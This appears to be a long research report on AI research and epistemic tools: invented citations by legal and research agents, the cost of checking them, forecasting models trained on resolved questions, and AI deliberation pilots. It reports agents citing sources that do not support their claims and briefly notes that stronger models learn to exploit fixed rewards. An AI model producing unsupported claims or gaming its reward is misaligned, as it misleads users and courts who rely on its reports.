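AI agents also introduce unsupported claims and citation errors as they pass material to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared sentences from each agent in three open-source research systems with the material that agent had received. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of sentences. In one of the systems, AI-Q, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. The agent that assembled AI-Q's final reports introduced 84.7% of the errors in them. About a third of that agent's errors were statements its material didn't support, and the rest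 were missing or incomplete citations.

### Invented cases in court

The New York lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca* made the problem widely known. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Legal publishers soon began marketing retrieval as a fix for hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested such claims between March and May 2024. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Legal experts graded each answer by hand. They failed an answer if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and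 marked it incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | False or wrongly sourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | about 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three tools made fewer such errors than GPT-4 did without retrieval, but some of their errors were serious. Westlaw's tool, for example, described a Supreme Court ruling as the opposite of what the court had decided.

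These rates no longer describe what lawyers can buy. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool shortly after the test. By October 2025, the testing firm Vals AI had found that both legal and general AI tools were more accurate than lawyers at legal research, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The legal tools were still better than the general ones at citing their sources.

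Still, invented cases kept reaching the courts. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve lawyers. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that journalists found at least 25 affected cases in those two countries in 2026. Using AI to search the internet doesn't always prevent this. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case, apparently taken from an AI answer to an internet search.

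The number of cases may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. The counts for the latest quarters could still rise as he finds more decisions, and the database can't include errors that no court noticed.

Liu and colleagues were less optimistic in May. They gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive models from the free version of ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The share that were invented or attached to the wrong case fell from about 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o model, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The newest model they tested dates from November 2025, before the fall in Charlotin's figures began, so both accounts could be right.

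### Invented references in science

A scientific reference is even easier to look up than a court case, because anyone can search for the title. For *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues used software to look up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections. Some real references never match because of formatting problems or gaps in the indexes, so the researchers counted only the increase in unmatched references over the level before ChatGPT. By August 2025, this increase was between 0.2% and 1.9% of references, depending on the collection. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimate that the four collections gained nearly 147,000 invented references in 2025.

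A separate study in The Lancet found a fabricated reference in 1 of every 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023 and 1 of every 277 from early 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Rates are much higher in some parts of computer science. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) cites an investigation that found at least one AI fabrication in 60 of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Many such papers also get through review. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found invented references in nearly 300 papers published at three language technology conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025.

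Journals remove few of these errors. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Neither the authors nor the reviewers had checked that these cited works existed.

### How often do current agents get it wrong?

Research agents now nearly always link to real pages, but those pages often don't support the claims that cite them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions and had another model compare each claim with the page it cited. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

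When researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they combine too many sources.

Their scoring was strict. A claim failed if the cited page left it uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support all the uncited sentences before it. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) gives a lower figure for financial research, where readers couldn't verify 10% to 20% of claims from the sources cited. In one example, an agent wrote that Britain's competition authority had closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but cited the authority's page, which gives the date as 3 November.

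Some agents still invent web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked for cited addresses that didn't work and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. These accounted for 3.5% of the addresses cited by OpenAI's deep research agent and 13.3% of those cited by Google's. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they couldn't confirm this.

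Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests. The newest may do better, but newer models aren't always more careful. In Onweller and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77% and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 54%, while GPT-5.2 scored 59% and GPT-5.4 scored 48%.

### What checking costs

The time a research tool saves is the time the work takes by hand, minus the time spent running the tool, minus the time spent checking:

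Time saved = H − T − N × c

Here H is the hours the report would take by hand, T is the hours the tool takes, N is the number of citations and c is the time needed to check each one. Suppose a report would take 10 hours by hand, and a tool writes it in half an hour with 40 citations. If each citation takes 6 minutes to check, checking takes 4 hours and the user saves 5.5 hours. If each takes 15 minutes, checking takes 10 hours and the user loses half an hour. The user breaks even at a little over 14 minutes per citation.

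Six minutes may be enough to open a web page and find a date, but working out whether a long court opinion supports a legal argument can easily take more than 15. Someone doing the research by hand would have to read the same sources, so fully checking the tool's output still requires much of the work of doing the research without it.

Longer reports take more time to check. In Rao and colleagues' data, Google's deep research agent gave an average of 113 web addresses per question, which would take more than 11 hours to check at 6 minutes each. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models cite more cases per document, including more obscure ones that take longer to verify.

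Improvements in accuracy won't soon remove the need to check. If each citation has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a report with 40 citations contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99^40, or 33%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require an error rate of about 1 citation in 780. Fewer reports would contain errors if the errors were clustered in a few of them. But Zhao and colleagues found invented references spread thinly over many papers, so independence is a reasonable assumption for that kind of error.

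Whether a check is worth the time depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A 6-minute check on a citation with a 1% chance of being wrong is worth doing if an undetected error would do more harm than losing 10 hours of work. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the threshold rises to 100 hours. An analyst who would lose an hour over a bad citation in an internal note could stop checking once the error rate fell below 10%, but a lawyer who might lose a case or a licence would need a far more accurate tool.

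*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of producing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so people will be under growing pressure to use the output unchecked. The 800 cases involving lawyers show that many lawyers don't check it, although *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) considers law an exception because the penalties for not checking are high enough to make lawyers do it.

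### Who answers for the mistake?

Lawyers owe courts competence, diligence and honesty, and can't delegate these duties, as *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) explains. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court referred a lawyer for possible discipline over two fictitious citations. She said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court didn't determine where the citations came from, but repeated that lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). Florida has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

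Judges have punished individual lawyers. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). In November 2026, a Delaware court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, recounts that the lawyer had learned that quotations in his brief didn't exist and had "corrected" them by deleting the quotation marks, which left his false account of real cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

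Users also misunderstand what their tools do. In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed that her AI platform was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. The platform did neither, and nonexistent cases appeared in eight filings.

When the person filing a document doesn't check it, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to. Liu and colleagues point out that people without a lawyer are the least able to check, because many American opinions are available only through expensive databases. In Canada, the nonprofit CanLII publishes judgments for free, and one tribunal noted that a simple search would show whether a case exists.

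The duty to check hasn't kept lawyers from using AI. In a 2026 survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But the duty limits how much time lawyers can save with AI, and it would still apply if they had a better model.

### Making checks cheaper

One remedy is to link each claim to the exact passage it came from. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) notes that current research agents leave no record of which passages led to which claims. If these links shortened each check from 15 minutes to 6, the tool in the example above would save 5.5 hours instead of losing half an hour.

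Extracts from sources can help the agents too. Hirsch and colleagues gave the agent that assembles the report the original extracts instead of another agent's notes, and told it to avoid unsourced information. Together, the two changes added about 5 percentage points to the share of claims that the cited sources supported. This gain is modest, and it measures the report's quality, not the time a reader saves. An extract can also mislead by leaving out important context, as 4% to 6% of the extracts from two of the systems did.

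Automatic checkers catch invented sources very well. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests whether a web address works and whether it ever existed. The share of broken addresses in their answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model used the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had flagged. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers a free service that checks court case citations against the more than 18 million in its database.

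Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from real legal briefs, added some false case summaries that AI had written, and had GPT-5 look for the errors using legal databases and the web. As Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, report, it caught:

- all of the nonexistent cases and 97.1% of the mismatched case names
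- 84.0% of the false accounts of what a case decided
- 82.6% of the misquotations
- 18.2% of the wrong page numbers, which free databases often leave out

It caught 82.8% of the errors overall, but 52% of its warnings were false alarms.

Even a checker this imperfect could save a lot of time. About a quarter of the citations in the test set were wrong. If each warning refers to one citation, these figures imply that the checker flagged roughly 30% of the correct ones. In a 40-citation report where 1% of citations are wrong, it would flag about 12. At 15 minutes each, checking only those would take 3 hours, compared with 10 hours for all 40. The chance of missing an error would be about 7%, compared with 33% if nobody checked anything. But a lawyer would still be responsible for the 28 citations that the checker had passed.

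The simplest way to reduce the checking is to sample. If 8 of a report's 40 citations are wrong, checking 10 at random will turn up at least one of them 92% of the time. If only one is wrong, the same sample will miss it three times out of four. Sampling can therefore identify a report that is too unreliable to use, but not confirm that one is safe to file in court.

### People make citation errors too

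Perhaps AI tools face a standard that people don't meet either. GPT-5 found more than ten mistakes by lawyers in the briefs Liu and colleagues used, all filed before 2022. One lawyer had written volume 216 instead of 276, and another had misquoted a single word. The whole data set has about 4,500 citations, so the human error rate is at least 0.2%, and probably higher because the checker misses some errors. People also get the substance wrong. The researchers compared with PaperQA2 did so in about a quarter of their answers.

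These figures are a good reason to run automatic checkers on everyone's work, and they also mean that a tool doesn't have to be perfect to be worth using. But the 0.2% is a minimum that includes small slips, while GPT-5.1 invented or misattributed 6.57% of its legal citations. A reader can usually find a case by its name even if the volume number is wrong, but may search several databases before concluding that an invented case doesn't exist.

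Human authors have also usually read at least part of what they cite, and can explain a doubtful passage if asked. A senior lawyer who has worked with a junior colleague for years knows which parts of that colleague's work need checking. To trust an AI tool the same way, the lawyer would need to know its error rate on similar work, measured again whenever the developer changes the model.

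## How far do missing data and missing ways to score answers hold tools back?

Measuring a tool's error rate requires knowing the right answers. In programming this is easy, because a computer can run tests that show within seconds whether the code works. For many research and policy questions, the right answer is expensive to establish, or people learn it late or never. If developers can't build a good tool without right answers to check it against, better models alone won't end the application lag in those fields.

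### Why coding tools came early

Tests help at every stage of building and using a coding agent, a model that writes, runs and revises programs. During training, the developer rewards the model when its program passes. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Group Verification-based Policy Optimization for Interactive Coding Agents*, credit such training with significant improvements in coding agents, and note that when a program fails to run, the failure also gives feedback partway through a task. To improve the product, the developer can try two versions on the same thousand bugs overnight and keep the better one. The finished agent can test its own work before the user sees it.

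Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* gives this access to ground truth as part of the reason coding agents are so good. But models could also learn from an enormous amount of public code, and the people who built the coding tools were among their first users. The early arrival of these tools therefore doesn't show how much the tests alone contributed.

Even in programming, tests cover only some of the work. *The Verification Horizon*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses tests to score general coding but a list of criteria to score the parts of software that users see.

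### How soon and how surely can someone score an answer?

| Task | When a score arrives | How sure the score is | Scored examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range forecast | Days to months | High | Hundreds of thousands |
| Citation check | Once someone reads the source | Fairly high, though readers can disagree | As many as someone pays to check |
| Long-range forecast | Years or decades | High in the end | Few that current models don't already know |
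| Policy advice | Months or years after the decision | Low | Dozens in recent tests |
| Conceptual or philosophical work | Perhaps never | Very low | No agreed set |

Short-range forecasts are the easiest answers to score because software can look up most outcomes without an expert reading anything, although they have to wait for the outcome, while a citation can be checked immediately. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) drew its 3,000 test questions from more than 600,000 resolved questions on a single prediction market, Polymarket.

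Policy questions are much scarcer. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tests models on the effects of real policies in 11 countries, but has only 40 cases because each one needs established evidence of cause and effect. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) also has 40 questions about how activity in a fact-checking system on the Chinese social network Weibo changed after five policy events. Nobody could observe what would have happened without the policies, so the researchers estimated it from earlier data and counted any difference within 20% as no change. The right answers therefore depend partly on an estimate, and a different threshold could change some of them.

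Forty questions are too few to guide a tool's development. If a tool gets 70% of them right, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so its developer can't tell whether a new prompt has raised its accuracy by 5 points. With 3,000 questions, the margin would be less than 2 points. The Weibo questions also cover only five events, so their real margin is even wider.

For long-range forecasts, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests training capable models only on old data. A model that had read nothing written after 2005, for example, could forecast events in 2025, and its developer could score the answers immediately.

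### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

When developers have the data, as they do for short-range forecasting, they can use it to train models. They give a model a question with news from before a cutoff date, let it make several forecasts, and use reinforcement learning to reward the forecasts that assigned a higher probability to what happened.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 5,120 questions that software had generated from news reports. On 293 Metaculus questions, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247, barely better than answering 50% every time, to 0.179. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved the score only to 0.239, so most of the gain didn't come from smoothing out random variation. The trained model also beat a Qwen3 model seven times its size, which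 scored 0.211.

The paper compares the model only with others from the Qwen family. Turtel's company, Lightning Rod, had earlier tested Foresight-32B, a forecaster built on the same Qwen model, on live questions due to resolve within a month. The company's *Foresight-32B Beats Frontier LLMs on Live Polymarket Predictions* reports that the forecaster beat models including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That test began in July 2025, before GPT-5 came out.

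In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built a larger data set and used it to train OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters. They used open-ended questions, such as who will become prime minister, because a model can get a yes-or-no question right half the time with bad reasoning. One model wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, and another filtered these down to 52,000. More than 40% of the questions that had passed the first checks contained their own answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the forecaster worse. OpenForecaster had a better Brier score on new questions than gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI about 15 times its size, but it did worse than a few larger models on Metaculus questions.

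Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how the forecasting company Mantic then trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 resolved questions. In a backtest on a 2025 Metaculus tournament, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where answering 50% to everything earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. This is equivalent to raising the typical probability it gave to what happened from 65% to 69%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored only marginally lower with no special training in forecasting. The training questions also covered the period of the tournament and the months after it, so the model may have learned something about what happened then.

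In Mantic's experiment, giving the model Mantic's research and forecasting tools improved its score more than training it on data did. Without the tools, training added only 3 points, and the trained model never reached the score that the untrained model got with the tools.

All three projects brought a weaker model close to the frontier models of the time, but none clearly passed them on general questions. They trained open models, so their results don't show how much the same data would improve the strongest closed models. The gains can be larger in a narrow field. According to Lightning Rod's *From Metric to Prediction*, a version of gpt-oss-120b was trained to forecast supply-chain disruptions, and 35% of its high-risk warnings were right, compared with 9% of GPT-5's.

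News archives had recorded the outcomes for years, but turning articles into good questions at this scale took capable models. In Chandak and colleagues' work, the model that wrote the training questions produced a usable one from about 21% of articles. A stronger, more expensive model, used for a smaller set, did so for 41%. Better models can therefore reduce a shortage of data when the facts are already on record.

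Training a model to forecast has also turned out to need only a modest amount of data. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* publishes a recipe that uses 1,024 questions, and most of the improvement comes in the first pass through them. But forecasting data go out of date, because newer models' training data already include the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by collecting forecasts on questions that are still open, waiting for the events, and training on the results. Three open-source agents improved over successive rounds.

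### Conditional forecasts

Suppose a minister asks for two conditional forecasts: how likely unemployment is to rise if a tax cut passes, and how likely if it fails. A forecaster answers 30% and 50%. The minister mainly wants to know the 20-point difference, but parliament will either pass the tax cut or reject it, so nobody can score both forecasts.

Even the half that resolves can mislead people about the policy's effect. Parliament may pass the tax cut because a recession has begun, and unemployment may then rise because of the recession, not the tax cut. As a possible remedy, Alexander describes forecasting many combinations of circumstances and comparing those that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for human forecasters but feasible, though expensive, for an AI system. He knows of no study of how well this works.

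In about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions, and the systems seemed partly to misunderstand what a conditional question was. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions but expected it to improve gradually. The institute is preparing a new test.

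*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses a game to score both halves of a conditional question, which are what happens with a given change and what happens without it. The researchers gave models a report on a partly played game of Freeciv, in which rival civilisations build cities and fight wars. They then copied the saved game, changed one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and let the software play on. When told about the change, all nine models tested gave forecasts that were closer, on average, to the new outcome.

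The models still forecast the altered games poorly. In one pilot, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was a real change, a switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, much worse than answering 50% every time. The model could handle conditional wording, but it predicted the consequences of the change poorly.

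Simulation also makes long-range forecasts quick to score. The nine models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for those 210 turns ahead. Success at Freeciv may not carry over to real policy, since the game has fixed rules and its computer players don't adapt as people do. Models' rankings on the game correlated only moderately (0.43) with their rankings on real-world questions.

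### Records that nobody keeps

To learn from past decisions, a model would need records of what the decision-makers knew, which options they considered, what they expected and what happened. Many organisations keep only the decision and perhaps a vote.

The US Federal Reserve publishes minutes three weeks after each interest-rate meeting, so researchers can see what a fuller record adds to the votes alone. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, added several features of these minutes to a model that forecasts the range of possible economic growth. The only one that helped was disagreement that appeared in the discussion but not in the vote. It reduced the model's forecasting loss by 4% to 6% on data the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

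Research data has a similar gap, because a published paper gives the argument that worked and usually leaves out the ideas its authors tried and dropped. A model trained on papers therefore gets few examples of researchers changing their minds. Forethought recommends recording researchers' internal discussions and collecting human judgements of what wise decisions look like. It wants this work to start now because the work takes human time, and more AI labour later may not speed it up much.

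Human judgements are also a noisy substitute for outcomes. Three people answered the policy questions in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, and their agreement was only 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A developer relying on such judgements would need several for every answer, which multiplies the cost.

### Can AI judges and rubrics stand in?

AI graders work well when they are given the right answer. In Chandak and colleagues' tests, two AI graders only had to decide whether a forecaster's answer meant the same as the known outcome. They agreed with each other on about 97% of answers, and manual checks found them right at least 95% of the time.

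Judging an answer without knowing the outcome is much harder. Turtel and colleagues point out that a judge in that position works from the same information as the forecaster, so training can pass on the judge's biases. The AI system that resolved their questions could read later news, so its decisions added evidence the forecaster didn't have.

Rubrics make the judge's job easier by splitting quality into separate items. For a policy memo, the items might be whether it gives the cost, considers an alternative and describes what happened when other countries tried the same policy. The judge can check each item fairly reliably, but a memo can satisfy all of them and still recommend the wrong policy. Rubrics have had some success with research reports, as in DRBench Pro, but that test measured coverage, and it is easier to list in advance what a report should cover than what good judgement requires.

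Researchers are now trying rubric rewards in forecasting too, as in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026). Forecasting is a good place to test them because developers can check whether forecasts that satisfy the rubric turn out to be more accurate. Developers of a philosophy assistant can't make that check, and they also have to keep revising their rubric, since *The Verification Horizon* finds that a stronger model eventually learns to exploit any fixed reward.

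### Do missing data delay tools or limit their quality?

Several tools already address questions that nobody can score, which suggests that missing data are not the main cause of the lag. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced AIRO, a public dashboard on which four general models forecast disasters as far ahead as 2100. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes one function that forecasts what happens under a condition and another that compares the options in a user's decision. Human experts also publish forecasts of this kind. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, biology and biosecurity experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities.

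People could also build short-range forecasting tools without first training specialised models. Mantic says that the most successful systems in forecasting tournaments had combined general models with scaffolds. Forethought expects that a general model's judgement can make most epistemic tools useful, and that the lack of ground truth becomes a problem when developers try to make them excellent. It thinks many useful tools could run on current models, and that too little development effort is now a bigger obstacle.

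OpenAI's deep research is a partial counterexample, because it depended on specially made training tasks. The team could create those tasks within months, but nobody could collect data on the results of a 20-year policy that quickly.

People may also be slower to adopt an existing tool when there are no known answers to check it against. Estimates from AIRO's models of the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 range from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), while a panel of human experts estimated 2%. An official can read these figures today, but there is no track record on comparable questions to help decide which to use.

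## How far have AI deliberation tools moved from laboratory to institutions?

Developers of a deliberation tool can ask participants straight away whether they accept what it wrote, whereas it can take years to find out whether a policy recommendation was right. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained a model on participants' ratings by November 2022. Four years later, the governments that have tried AI in public engagement use it mostly to sort comments, not to draft agreements.

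Deliberation tools can gather opinions, find groups of people who think alike, and draft statements that people who disagree can accept. The first two tasks don't require a language model, though a model helps when there are thousands of opinions to read.

### Polis before language models

Polis is an online platform for the first two jobs. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. One statement is supported by 90% of one group and 30% of the other, and a second statement is supported by 60% of each. Both have 60% support overall, so an ordinary poll would rank them equally, but only the second has majority support in both groups.

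Through a process called vTaiwan, volunteers and officials in Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to ask people how to regulate Uber. The government's later rules for ride-hailing drew on the points participants agreed on.

Bowling Green, Kentucky, tried Polis in 2018. The local newspaper publicized it, and about 2,000 of the city's 65,000 residents took part, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization*. They wrote more than 600 statements and cast nearly 250,000 votes. *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report* found that participants mostly wanted to discuss things they agreed on, such as traffic and local services. Residents could use the results to press officials to act, but officials had no duty to respond.

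*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that Polis works with votes on separate statements and makes little use of people's reasons. Language models might remove this limitation.

### How the Habermas Machine works

DeepMind's Habermas Machine does the third job. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure:

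1. Up to five participants each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on that person's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
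6. Each participant writes a private critique of that statement. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the participants rank those too.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the candidate statements in pairs. Suppose two of five people rank three statements in the order A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so it wins even though only one person ranked it first. The rule also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all 16.

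Tessler and colleagues found that this simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly participants endorsed the statements. The election relies on predictions from the second model, which was trained on real participants' rankings. That small model, from the 2022 Chinchilla family, did better than a prompted version of the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in 2024.

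### What the experiments found

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues had already built an earlier version by 2022. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on ratings from 1,524 people in Britain. Their system chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement instead of holding an election. More than 70% of the time, participants preferred its statements to those Chinchilla wrote with only a prompt. When a group had started out divided on a question, every member at least somewhat agreed with the system's statement 41% of the time.

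The researchers also secretly left out some people's opinions. Those people agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less than the others did on a seven-point scale, so the system wasn't just writing sentences that anyone would like. The whole study involved 3,211 people and cost about £46,000. At that price, the ability was latent in Chinchilla by the definition used here, at least for groups of four or five, since the model couldn't read many more opinions at once.

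The 2024 paper tested the full Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in Britain. In one experiment, 75 groups compared its statements with those of a human mediator. The mediators were not professionals but group members whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus for winning. Neither side's statements went through a round of critiques. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside judges found its statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

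Critiques seem to help. In three larger experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. The revised statements also gave more weight to dissenting minorities, who made up 29% of divided groups on average. Their weight was 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this as the gap between the shares of members on each side of an issue, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points. In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their scores didn't change. However, the groups also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the mediation procedure may matter more than whether an AI carries it out.

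In April and May 2023, the researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Real citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts first, but this one didn't, and no decision depended on its conclusions.

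### Kentucky

A newer set of tools had its first public pilot in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025, according to Kentucky to the World's *Civic Imagination Meets AI*. Residents again voted on each other's ideas in Polis, but Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, now used the Gemini model to sort and summarise the results. PBS reported that nearly 8,000 people cast more than a million votes in 33 days. Google Cloud's marketing page *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports a saving of 28 days of staff time.

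Participants cast an average of about 125 votes each in both 2018 and 2025. Sensemaker saved the organisers' time but not the residents'. *Habermolt* (2026) also argues that participants' attention limits AI mediation in general, because people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops.

The results feed into a 25-year plan for the area, and planners have had to translate them into the plan's categories. MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) called government action on the results the real test. Such action would be hard to trace to the exercise, because a city can build parks and housing for many reasons. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* describes a national version that recruited about 2,500 Americans across all congressional districts to discuss the country's future, but it was not part of any government's decision.

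### California

California's state government has used AI in three rounds of its Engaged California programme. In the first, in 2025, it asked survivors of the Los Angeles wildfires about recovery. According to Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*, specialists and community leaders used generative AI to turn 1,289 comments into 19 policy options. Participants then discussed and voted on the options, and the top five became an action plan. The programme had invited more than 3,000 people, but the options received only 3,977 votes in total, an average of about 209 each.

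The state lists work to bury power lines among its many responses to the plan, but Governor Gavin Newsom had signed an order to speed up that work in March 2025, when the programme was only starting to collect comments. The survivors may have strengthened the case for it, but they didn't cause the decision.

In the second round, more than 1,450 state employees offered over 2,500 ideas for making government more efficient, Perez reported for MeriTalk. The third round was open to every Californian and asked about AI, especially its effects on work. Engaged California's *What we heard* counts over 2,700 participants, or about 1 in 14,000 residents. The state also held small online discussions. The California Governor's Office promised in *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) that these groups would reflect the state's workforce, but the state chose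 their members by lottery from people who had already volunteered, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*.

The report on Californians' AI priorities came out on 13 October 2026. Support was strongest for holding AI companies accountable for harm, limiting the effects of AI's resource use, and setting rules for safe use. The report's recommendations will "help guide" policy, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), so officials don't have to follow them.

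AI played a modest part. Staff used a language model to ask questions about the comments and sort them for the report, according to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*.

### Britain

The British government's tool, Consult, is closer to routine use, though it is less of a deliberation tool. It sorts responses to public consultations into themes, which officials then check. The government runs about 500 consultations a year, and analysing one can take months and cost up to £100,000.

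Officials first tested Consult, an AI tool for analysing consultation responses, on a live consultation in February 2025, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*. The Scottish government used it on about 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures. Reviewers left its themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and their changes had little effect on which themes ranked highest. Civil Service World's *Civil service AI tool for consultation analysis passes first public test* reports that the responsible department still wanted more evaluation.

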